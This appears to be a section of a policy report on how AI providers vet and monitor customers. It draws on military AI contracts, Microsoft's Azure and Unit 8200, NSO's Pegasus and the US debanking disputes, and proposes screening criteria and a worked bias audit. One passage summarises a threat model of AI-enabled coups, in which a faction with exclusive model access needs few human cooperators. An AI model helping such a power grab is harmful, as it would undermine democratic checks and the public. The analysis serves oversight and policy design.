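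OpenAI relies more on monitoring how the military uses its models. The models stay in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own classifiers, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It says this lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI also argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could control a drone with a working link.

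If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract, but it is unclear whether it would after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's later cyber terms, which bar government users from offensive operations, suggest it is still willing to set some limits.

### What Microsoft could see

A cloud company may know even less than a model provider about how a government uses its services. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for airstrikes.

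Microsoft had looked into its work for the Israeli military earlier that year. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The Guardian's report led it to open a second review with an outside law firm.

Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the reviewers worked from the company's own business records, including accounts, contracts, emails and internal messages, and did not read anything the Israeli military had stored. The records showed how much storage the defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it was buying. A bill for thousands of terabytes does not show whether the customer is storing phone calls or satellite pictures, but the records matched enough of the Guardian's account for Microsoft to act. On September 25, Microsoft's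 president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

Smith also thanked the Guardian, because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself. Without them, the May finding of no evidence would probably have stood. Microsoft still could not say whether any recording had led to an airstrike, and it could not stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. The unit therefore probably kept its recordings even though Microsoft had enforced its terms.

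### What NSO Group said it checked

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can secretly take over a phone and read its messages or turn on its microphone. NSO sells only to government agencies, and its contracts allow them to use Pegasus only against serious crime and terrorism. Israel's defence ministry must also license each export.

In a June 2021 report, NSO said it reviewed each customer before a sale, considering the agency's planned use and the country's record on human rights, corruption and the rule of law. It said these reviews had led it to turn down more than $300 million of business. NSO also said that after a sale it did not operate Pegasus and could not see whom its customers were targeting. If someone reported misuse, it could demand the customer's logs and suspend a customer that refused. It said it had cut off five customers since 2016.

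Researchers and journalists repeatedly found that NSO's spyware, Pegasus, had been used against people who were neither criminals nor terrorists. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that someone had sent Pegasus links to a scientist and two campaigners who supported Mexico's tax on sugary drinks. In July 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of Pegasus on 37. NSO denied that the list was connected to its customers' targets, but this doesn't explain the traces on the phones. Still, 37 phones can't show how common misuse was.

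NSO's checks sometimes worked. In 2020 it warned Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, that someone might be using Pegasus against her and her lawyers during a custody case in London, and it later ended the contract. But NSO generally depended on victims to complain, and spyware is designed so that victims don't notice it. Outsiders often had better evidence than the seller. For example, WhatsApp detected attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019 because the attacks passed through its servers, and a US court held NSO liable for them in 2024.

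Like Microsoft, NSO checked intended use before the sale and investigated after outsiders complained. A government also licensed its exports. These controls revealed little about whom customers were watching between the sale and any complaint.

### Claude and the strikes on Iran

Maven, a software platform built by Palantir, helps the US military find and choose targets. It reportedly used Claude when the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what it could process before Maven.

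One of the early strikes hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports blame old intelligence and commanders who ignored warnings about it, and Newsweek reported in November that US officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. That is believable, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, but for the same reason it can't tell whether the military respected its limits. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. A human who approves each target keeps the strike outside the ban on fully autonomous weapons, even if that person has a minute to decide and nearly always agrees with the software.

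The records may not show clearly which model did what. In a sworn statement in June, a Pentagon official said that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to Maven's work during the war, helping the military to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If several models summarise reports, rank targets and draft recommendations, an investigator trying to trace a mistake to one of them would need the complete logs, which only the military and its contractors have.

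### Who should set the conditions?

The government that uses the model, the company that supplies it or the legislature could control how it is used. Each option seems reasonable while officials obey the law, but may seem less so if an agency breaks a statute by using a model to track the organisers of peaceful protests and classifies the programme as secret.

A government that sets its own conditions can write "all lawful uses" into the contract and have its own lawyers declare a programme lawful. In a similar case, a secret US court approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 2006. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. For years, a supplier that had promised to support all lawful uses would have had no obvious grounds to refuse to help with the programme.

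A company could cut the agency off if its contract forbade this kind of tracking and its classifiers could see the requests. It couldn't explain why in public, because the programme is secret, but its cleared staff could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. The agency would probably turn to another supplier. Levin's *AI and the DOD* lists eight companies that have agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks for lawful operational use. Rozenshtein concludes that one company's refusal can't constrain the government, though it can delay a programme and alert the few people its staff are allowed to tell.

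The conditions a government faces also depend on which company supplies it. Rozenshtein imagines a future administration whose AI supplier refuses to help with asylum applications or civil rights enforcement. Many people who supported Anthropic would want that administration to be able to change suppliers, and it should be able to. A rule that lets companies refuse also has to let governments switch, without letting them ruin the company that refused.

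A statute binds every supplier and stays in force when the president changes. By the summer of 2026, senators had introduced six bills on military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit some uses outright and require the military to show that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained people. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a clear chain of command for autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but none fully defines it or specifies how much time a person needs to review a target. O'Keefe (2026) suggests in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive should need Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

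But the agency in the example is already breaking a statute, so a second prohibition would not stop it. The Leahy laws have a similar weakness, since the executive branch that wants to help an ally also decides whether the ally's units have broken the rules. Requiring Congress to approve uses in advance would help more, because nobody would have to discover the abuse first. An agency could still hide a new use inside a system Congress had already approved.

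Congress is still the best place to set the rules, if it also gives someone outside the agency the means to catch violations. It could require agencies to keep complete logs and let cleared inspectors read them without the agency's permission. Inspectors could then learn from Maven's logs what Claude did in a particular strike, even if Anthropic never saw them. Congress could also protect a supplier that refuses a use or reports one to an inspector, so that the government could do no more in response than buy elsewhere. The Senate bills cover some of the monitoring, but the safeguards Just Security finds in them do not include protection for a supplier that refuses.

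## How can screening keep political affiliation out?

A process that lets a provider refuse dangerous customers also lets it refuse customers it dislikes. Political affiliation covers a person's party membership, donations, opinions and loyalties. Even a provider that wants to ignore politics has to ask some questions that come close to it, such as whether a government controls the applicant. Four facts about an applicant are easy to confuse:

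| Fact | Where a provider would find it | Does it bear on use? |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant holds a political view | Articles, speeches, social media | Almost never |
| It belongs to a party or gives it money | Party records, donation registers | Not by itself |
| A state legally controls it | Ownership registers, statutes, board appointments | Often, because the state can redirect its work |
| It is under sanctions | Official lists | The law usually requires refusal, whatever the use |

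A group's views are relevant to how it would use an AI system when they amount to a plan. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo taught that the world was about to end. It also built laboratories, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and released sarin on the city's subway in 1995. Many harmless religious groups also expect the end of the world, so a provider that refused every group with that belief would turn away many honest people. The provider should instead refuse a group that has said it wants to cause the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

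State-owned laboratories are harder to judge. Governments own many of the laboratories that respond to epidemics, so refusing all of them would keep biology models from some of the people who most need them. But the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The provider should ask who can give the laboratory orders, whether it shares staff or buildings with the military, and whether outside scientists can visit. The provider can reasonably approve one state laboratory and refuse another, but it shouldn't change its decision just because a different party wins an election in the laboratory's country.

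An opposition party's security team needs good tools because political parties are targets for hackers. In 2016, Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic National Committee's network and leaked its emails. A provider mainly needs to know that the party owns its network and can authorise tests of it. Either the opposition or the governing party might be tempted to break into the other's systems; the Watergate burglars worked for a sitting president's campaign. Both parties should get the same access, limited to their own systems.

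The case gets harder if the government has banned the party, as Russia did in 2021 when it declared Alexei Navalny's organisations extremist. The provider then has to make a political choice about whose lists of banned groups to follow, though it can at least announce that choice before anyone applies.

The Belarusian Cyber-Partisans, who oppose President Alexander Lukashenko, said in January 2022 that they had attacked the state railway's computers to slow Russian troop movements. Many people sympathise with them, but by their own account they break into systems without the owner's permission, which vetting for security tools is meant to catch. A provider should refuse them, as it should refuse a pro-government group that did the same. The Cyber-Partisans could fairly reply that AI companies also supply armies, which break into systems too. Armies do so with legal authority, and governments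 decide who has that authority, so even a rule about conduct favours states over their opponents. Still, a provider that made exceptions for good causes would have to judge every cause. If an organisation only defends the Cyber-Partisans in print, the provider should ignore that view when screening it.

### Operation Choke Point and the debanking dispute

American banks have argued for more than a decade about whether politics affects whom they serve. "Debanking" means closing a customer's account or refusing to open one, often without an explanation.

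The argument began with Operation Choke Point, an initiative that Justice Department staff proposed in November 2012. It aimed to stop fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks and payment companies that moved their money. Separately, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had published a list of merchants it associated with high risk. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* counts 30 categories on the list, most of them legal. The list included gun sellers and payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans.

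Investigators disagreed about what the FDIC had done. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) concluded that senior officials opposed payday lending on personal grounds and meant the list to influence banks. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015) found no evidence that the FDIC had used the list to target banks. In a sample of 23 banks, it found that payday lenders were the only listed businesses banks had been pressured to drop.

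Much of that pressure was informal. FDIC staff used "moral suasion", a term the agency had never defined, to talk banks out of working with payday lenders. The inspector general cleared five officials of pursuing personal or political agendas, and concluded that they had acted on a "widely-held understanding" that the agency's leaders disliked the business. This shows how leaders' dislike of a business can affect bank customers without anyone giving an order. The Justice Department ended the operation in August 2017, after complaints from Republicans in Congress, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017).

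Conservatives later complained that banks were closing accounts because of their customers' politics. Reuters reviewed 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts that a federal consumer agency had received since 2012. Only 35, or 0.4%, contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", and none of those included proof, according to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). Brian Knight of the Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, responded that banks don't have to tell customers much, so many may not know why they lost an account. He is right that customers can't report a motive they don't know about.

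President Trump had already signed an executive order on the subject that August, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). The order says that banks must base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It tells regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the risk that a customer will make a bank look bad, and to look for banks that had refused service to people because of their politics or religion.

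One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reported on the nine largest national banks in October 2026. After reading nearly 100,000 complaints, it found that the banks' reputation-risk policies lacked clear standards. In one of its examples, WePay, a payment company owned by JPMorgan, closed the accounts of several merchants selling Trump-related goods. In another, TD Bank told an organisation that had applied for a pandemic loan that its statements about immigrants were "inconsistent with TD's values", according to The Blaze's *Feds accuse nine top banks of de-banking* (2026). In a third, another bank turned away an educational group because the group endorsed only Democrats.

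This evidence shows that some refusals were political, but it gives very little indication of how common such refusals are. The OCC's head called it "irrefutable". Cato Institute's *What the OCC’s Debanking Report Shows—and Leaves Unanswered* counts only about 13 suspected political or religious cases in the report, which was published without the banks' side of the story. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* points out that the OCC admitted it couldn't measure the full extent of the practice. The OCC was also carrying out an order from a president who says that banks turned him away.

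The banks had reasons to be cautious. Townhall's *The Debanking Scandal Started in Washington, Not Wall Street* (2026), a conservative opinion column, quotes a Wells Fargo review of a possible client in the gun industry, in which the bank warned of "greater supervisory pressure to move away from lending to the firearms industry" under President Biden. JPMorgan blamed years of second-guessing by regulators for a "culture of caution", according to Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*. Both explanations serve the interests of those offering them, but they are consistent with what the inspector general found at the FDIC.

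Regulators have since changed the rules for their own conduct more than the rules for banks. The OCC and FDIC's *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) forbids examiners from criticising a bank over reputation risk or encouraging it to drop customers for their views. It took effect on June 9, 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). To justify the rule, the OCC checked its past ratings and found that reputation scores did not help predict which banks would fail once it accounted for the standard ratings of their condition. The rule still lets banks refuse customers on their own initiative. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities* (2026) reports that the OCC is considering a further rule against political discrimination by banks.

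An AI company may likewise be tempted to refuse a controversial group because serving it could lead to embarrassing headlines, even if the group never misused the model.

### How politics enters without a political rule

Vague criteria let reviewers bring in their own politics. If an AI company asks whether an applicant is "trustworthy" or "aligned with our values", two reviewers could read those words in opposite ways. Criteria that sound neutral can also be political. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an order from President Trump that limits government purchases to AI models with "ideological neutrality". The order treats concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as ideological, so a company that wants to sell to the government has to accept one side's idea of neutrality.

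Reviewers may favour their own side even when the criteria are clear. In 2015 the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to choose between two students for a scholarship. When the applications hinted at different parties, about 80% of partisans chose the student from their own party, and most did so even when the other student had better grades. Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent employers 1,200 invented job applications, some mentioning work for a party. Democrats were about 2.4 percentage points more likely than Republicans to hear back in a liberal county, and Republicans were about 5.6 points more likely than Democrats to hear back in a conservative one. Neither experiment tested professional reviewers with written criteria, who may do better.

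Screening can also use nationality as a proxy for loyalty. A Chinese democracy activist in exile may hold the same passport as the officials she fled, so a rule based on nationality treats them alike. Recent bank account closures are a warning. American Banker's *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* connects some closures in 2026 to the Trump administration's immigration policy, and the customers often got no explanation.

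Unpublished lists, such as the list of about 20 companies that first got GPT-5.6 Sol, are even harder to check. Politics could affect such a list even if the government rejected no one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that companies whose fortunes depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. An AI company choosing whom to propose for access could leave out a critic of the administration to avoid trouble, and officials would never see the name.

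### Why politicians get a closer look

Banks have one legitimate reason to ask about politics. They must identify *politically exposed persons*, meaning people in prominent public positions and their families and close associates. These customers can face enhanced due diligence because public office brings opportunities to take bribes.

Most ministers are honest, though, and their position shows only that they have an opportunity for corruption. FATF, the international standard-setter, therefore says that banks should not refuse people simply for being politically exposed. Refusal would shut legislators out of banking for holding office, and their children for being related to them. The category also covers senior officials of any important party, in government or in opposition, so a bank that applies it properly doesn't favour either side.

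An AI company could treat a minister's office the same way. It could ask which staff will use a hacking tool and on whose systems, require a senior employee to approve the application, and review the logs more often. It would have no reason to ask which party the minister belongs to.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, the law protects people most strongly from political discrimination by the government. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), a towing company said a city had removed it from the city's list of towing firms because its owner had refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and had supported his opponent. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, decided the same day, a rubbish collector said he had lost a county contract because he criticised the commissioners. The Supreme Court held in both cases that the Constitution's protection of free speech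 extends to independent contractors. The government can still end a contract over what a contractor says if its interest in running the service outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking.

These cases suggest that an agency could not lawfully remove an American company from a list of trusted partners over its owner's political donations. But the Court in *Umbehr* expressly left open whether first-time applicants are protected, and most companies that want a restricted model would be applying for the first time. Foreign recipients abroad have even less protection, as the Court's 2020 ruling on the anti-prostitution pledge showed.

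An official can also try to act through a private company. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the group had made a plausible case that she coerced companies she regulated to punish its speech. The ruling would cover an official who threatened an AI company to make it cut off an opposition group. Its practical value is limited, however, because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

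Government pressure can also be hard to prove, though Vullo put her advice in writing. Social media users who complained of similar pressure by the Biden administration lost in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because they hadn't linked their harm to what officials did, which they needed to do to have standing to sue. An applicant who can't find out why a company refused it would have the same trouble making that link.

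AI companies have much more freedom when they act on their own. The Constitution's free-speech clause doesn't bind them, and federal civil rights laws cover traits such as race and religion but generally not political opinion. A few places, such as Washington, D.C., prohibit businesses from discriminating by political affiliation. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, called the practices in the OCC's preliminary findings "100% legal" in a post quoted by Banking Dive. The same freedom protects a company that wants to refuse a government, as Anthropic did, and a law that forced AI companies to serve everyone would weaken that protection.

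The European Union instead restricts the information, through its General Data Protection Regulation, which forbids organisations to process personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and it's doubtful that they do if refusing means losing access. Another exception covers opinions that people have plainly made public themselves. The EU's top court ruled in 2022 that the ban on processing sensitive data also covers facts that reveal such traits indirectly, so a provider can't easily avoid it by inferring someone's politics from their donations. The regulation protects people but not organisations, so it would protect a party's security staff more than the party itself.

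### Exclusive access for one faction

Unfair refusals harm the applicants, and a list that admits only one political faction could harm everyone else too. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, 2025) argues that people who want to seize a state have usually needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer people. A small group with sole access to the best system for hacking, weapons design and planning could build power while its rivals had nothing comparable.

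Screening is relevant because leaders could demand exclusive access to AI systems on grounds of "security or productivity", according to a summary of *AI-enabled coups*. Companies and governments already restrict models on security grounds, often with good reason. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applies the argument to Project Glasswing, and warns that attacking critical infrastructure takes fewer people and less skill with a model like Mythos.

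Glasswing seems a poor example of the danger because its partners include competing companies with no obvious shared political goal, and nobody has shown that Mythos could help a faction take over a country. A recipient list that one official controls is more worrying. President Trump's order of June 2 already allows the government a head start of up to 30 days on a new model. A month is short, but a later president could ask for a year and give the same reason.

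Davidson recommends sharing the most advanced systems with several kinds of institution, and says governments should buy critical systems from more than one independent provider. Each new recipient adds a risk of leaks or misuse, but a short vetted list could be enough to avoid a monopoly. If a security agency, the legislature's technical staff and several private defenders all had the model, nobody would have exclusive access. Those institutions would also need to answer to different people, since five agencies under one president could all receive the same order.

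### Rules that would help, and where each fails

A provider should publish a closed list of criteria, each tied to use, and refuse applicants on no other ground. For a penetration-testing tool, the list could cover identity, legal control, the target owner's permission, past unauthorised break-ins, the applicant's own security and any legal ban. WePay and TD could not have justified their refusals under such a list, because selling Trump hats is not a sign of payment fraud. The rule fails if any criterion is as vague as "trust". It also can't deal with a danger nobody foresaw, so the provider might allow itself a temporary refusal of, say, 30 days while it writes and publishes a new criterion.

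AI companies should drop any criterion that doesn't predict misuse, as bank regulators did with reputation risk. AI companies will find it harder to test whether a criterion predicts misuse, since they have few confirmed cases among vetted customers.

Reviewers should take their evidence from public registries where they can, such as company registers and certification directories. The provider has to name the registries, because US campaign donations are in a public register too. Searches of news coverage or advocacy groups' ratings are riskier. Townhall reports that WePay closed the account of a religious non-profit because the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, had labelled it a hate group. Relying on such a label in effect lets an outside campaigner decide who gets service. Informal groups don't appear in registries, so the provider needs some alternative for volunteers.

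The person who judges the application should not see the applicant's politics. One employee could verify who the applicant is and who controls it, and look for past break-ins. A second would then assess the work from a file with names, donations and party posts removed. Removing these details is easy when a penetration tester's CV mentions a party. It works less well for an opposition party's security team, because the party is the applicant. The file could describe "a national membership organisation with 60 staff", but the reviewer might still guess who it is.

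Refused applicants need written reasons. Under a 2019 settlement with payday lenders, the FDIC agreed to put criticisms of banks in written examination reports and to stop making "informal suggestions", according to Morgan Lewis' *FDIC Settlement with Payday Lenders Drives One More Nail* (2019). For accounts opened since late April 2026, UK banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing them. The change followed a dispute over the private bank Coutts' closure of the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023. Farage used data-protection law to get the bank's internal papers, which discussed his political views along with his finances. A law firm hired by the bank's owner found the decision lawful and mainly commercial.

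A biased reviewer can always write down an acceptable reason for rejecting an applicant, but a written reason gives the applicant something to disprove. It also lets an auditor check whether the provider approved others with the same supposed fault.

Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the original decision, can see the whole file, and has the power to reverse the decision. The provider should also set a deadline for deciding appeals and offer a lower tier of access in the meantime, because an opposition party gains very little from winning its appeal three months after an election.

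Providers should also publish how many applicants they refuse, by country, type of organisation and criterion, and how many win on appeal. These figures would be better at revealing a sudden change, such as a jump in refusals of campaign groups after a new government takes office. They would not have exposed the OCC's 13 or so cases, which would be hard to notice among thousands of ordinary refusals. Providers would have to merge small categories so that nobody could identify individual applicants.

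Finally, access decisions should not belong to sales staff, who gain from approving a large customer, or to the executive branch, which gains from excluding its critics. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to have its auditor, the GAO, or a similar body outside the executive branch test government AI for hidden loyalties. The GAO could also audit access decisions, but it probably couldn't make them for the government, since the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an officer it can remove. It would be more practical for company reviewers to decide, a panel from outside the company to hear appeals, and the GAO to audit any list that officials help draw up.

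Officials sometimes know things that a company doesn't, for instance that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. They could present their evidence to panel members with security clearances. The applicant still couldn't respond to evidence it hadn't seen, but someone other than its accuser would have assessed that evidence.

### An audit with matched applications

A provider can test its own reviewers for political bias. For example, an auditor could write 400 realistic applications and make two versions of each, one listing the applicant as treasurer of a local party branch and the other as treasurer of a sports club, so that both show the same experience. The auditor would insert the applications after the identity check, which invented people would fail, and randomly assign the two versions to different reviewers who don't know about the test.

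| | Approved with the political signal | Refused with the political signal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without it | 272 | 48 |
| Refused without it | 16 | 64 |

The approval rates follow from adding the cells:

*Without the signal: (272 + 48) ÷ 400 = 320 ÷ 400 = 80%.*

*With the signal: (272 + 16) ÷ 400 = 288 ÷ 400 = 72%.*

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 336 pairs in which both copies got the same answer, since they don't favour either version. That leaves 64 pairs. If the signal made no difference, these should split about evenly, 32 each way, much like 64 tosses of a coin. The actual split is 48 to 16:

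*McNemar statistic = (48 − 16)² ÷ (48 + 16) = 1,024 ÷ 64 = 16.*

A value above about 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A split at least as lopsided as this one would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits. The true gap is probably between 4 and 12 percentage points.

Because the auditor assigned the copies at random, this would be strong evidence that mentioning the party lowered an applicant's chance of approval. The 16 pairs that went the other way mostly show that reviewers are inconsistent, and they don't contradict that conclusion.

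The audit would not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. It also wouldn't show whether reviewers dislike this particular party or mark down any applicant who mentions politics. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the test with the other main parties. The audit wouldn't show how many real applicants lost access either, since most never mention a party.

A clean result would also need careful interpretation. With a tenth as many pairs and the same proportions, the statistic would be only 1.6, and the auditor could easily miss a real gap of 8 points. Opposite biases in two groups of reviewers could also cancel each other out. The audit covers only the reviewers, so it wouldn't show whether the company had failed to invite some applicants.

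### Uneven results and gamed criteria

Neutral criteria can still exclude some groups more than others. The Cato Institute cites reports that Muslims in the United States are more than twice as likely as the general public to have trouble with financial institutions. Many of the problems involve international transfers and automatic keyword flags, and Cato suspects that geography explains more than religion. A bank could apply its rules on transfers to high-risk countries evenly and still burden members of one religion most. The OCC found that banks' restrictions on whole industries may have hurt small businesses more, while banks made exceptions to keep lucrative customers.

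A rule that never mentions politics can still exclude some political groups more than others. A matched audit, which compares decisions on two copies of an application that differ only in political affiliation, can't detect this because both copies meet the same criteria. The provider has to ask of each criterion how much misuse it prevents, whom it excludes and whether another test would work as well. For example, if a rule that applicants must have been registered for a year keeps out new campaign groups, the provider could accept confirmation from an established organisation that knows them. Some unevenness will remain. That is acceptable when the criterion predicts misuse, but the provider should have evidence that it does.

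The other objection to publishing the criteria is that some malicious applicants will study them and find ways to appear to meet them. But a criterion that is hard to fake, such as the target owner's permission, is almost as effective when published, and the provider can keep its methods for spotting forgeries secret.

Providers can also game rules. After states such as Florida passed laws on fair access to banking, many banks replaced their bans on certain industries with "heightened" risk labels and extra reviews. The OCC said it could not rule out that a customer's industry still weighed heavily on the banks' decisions. An AI company could delete "reputation" from its criteria and keep refusing the same applicants on "security" grounds. Repeating the matched audit after each change of wording would show whether the reviewers' decisions had changed too.
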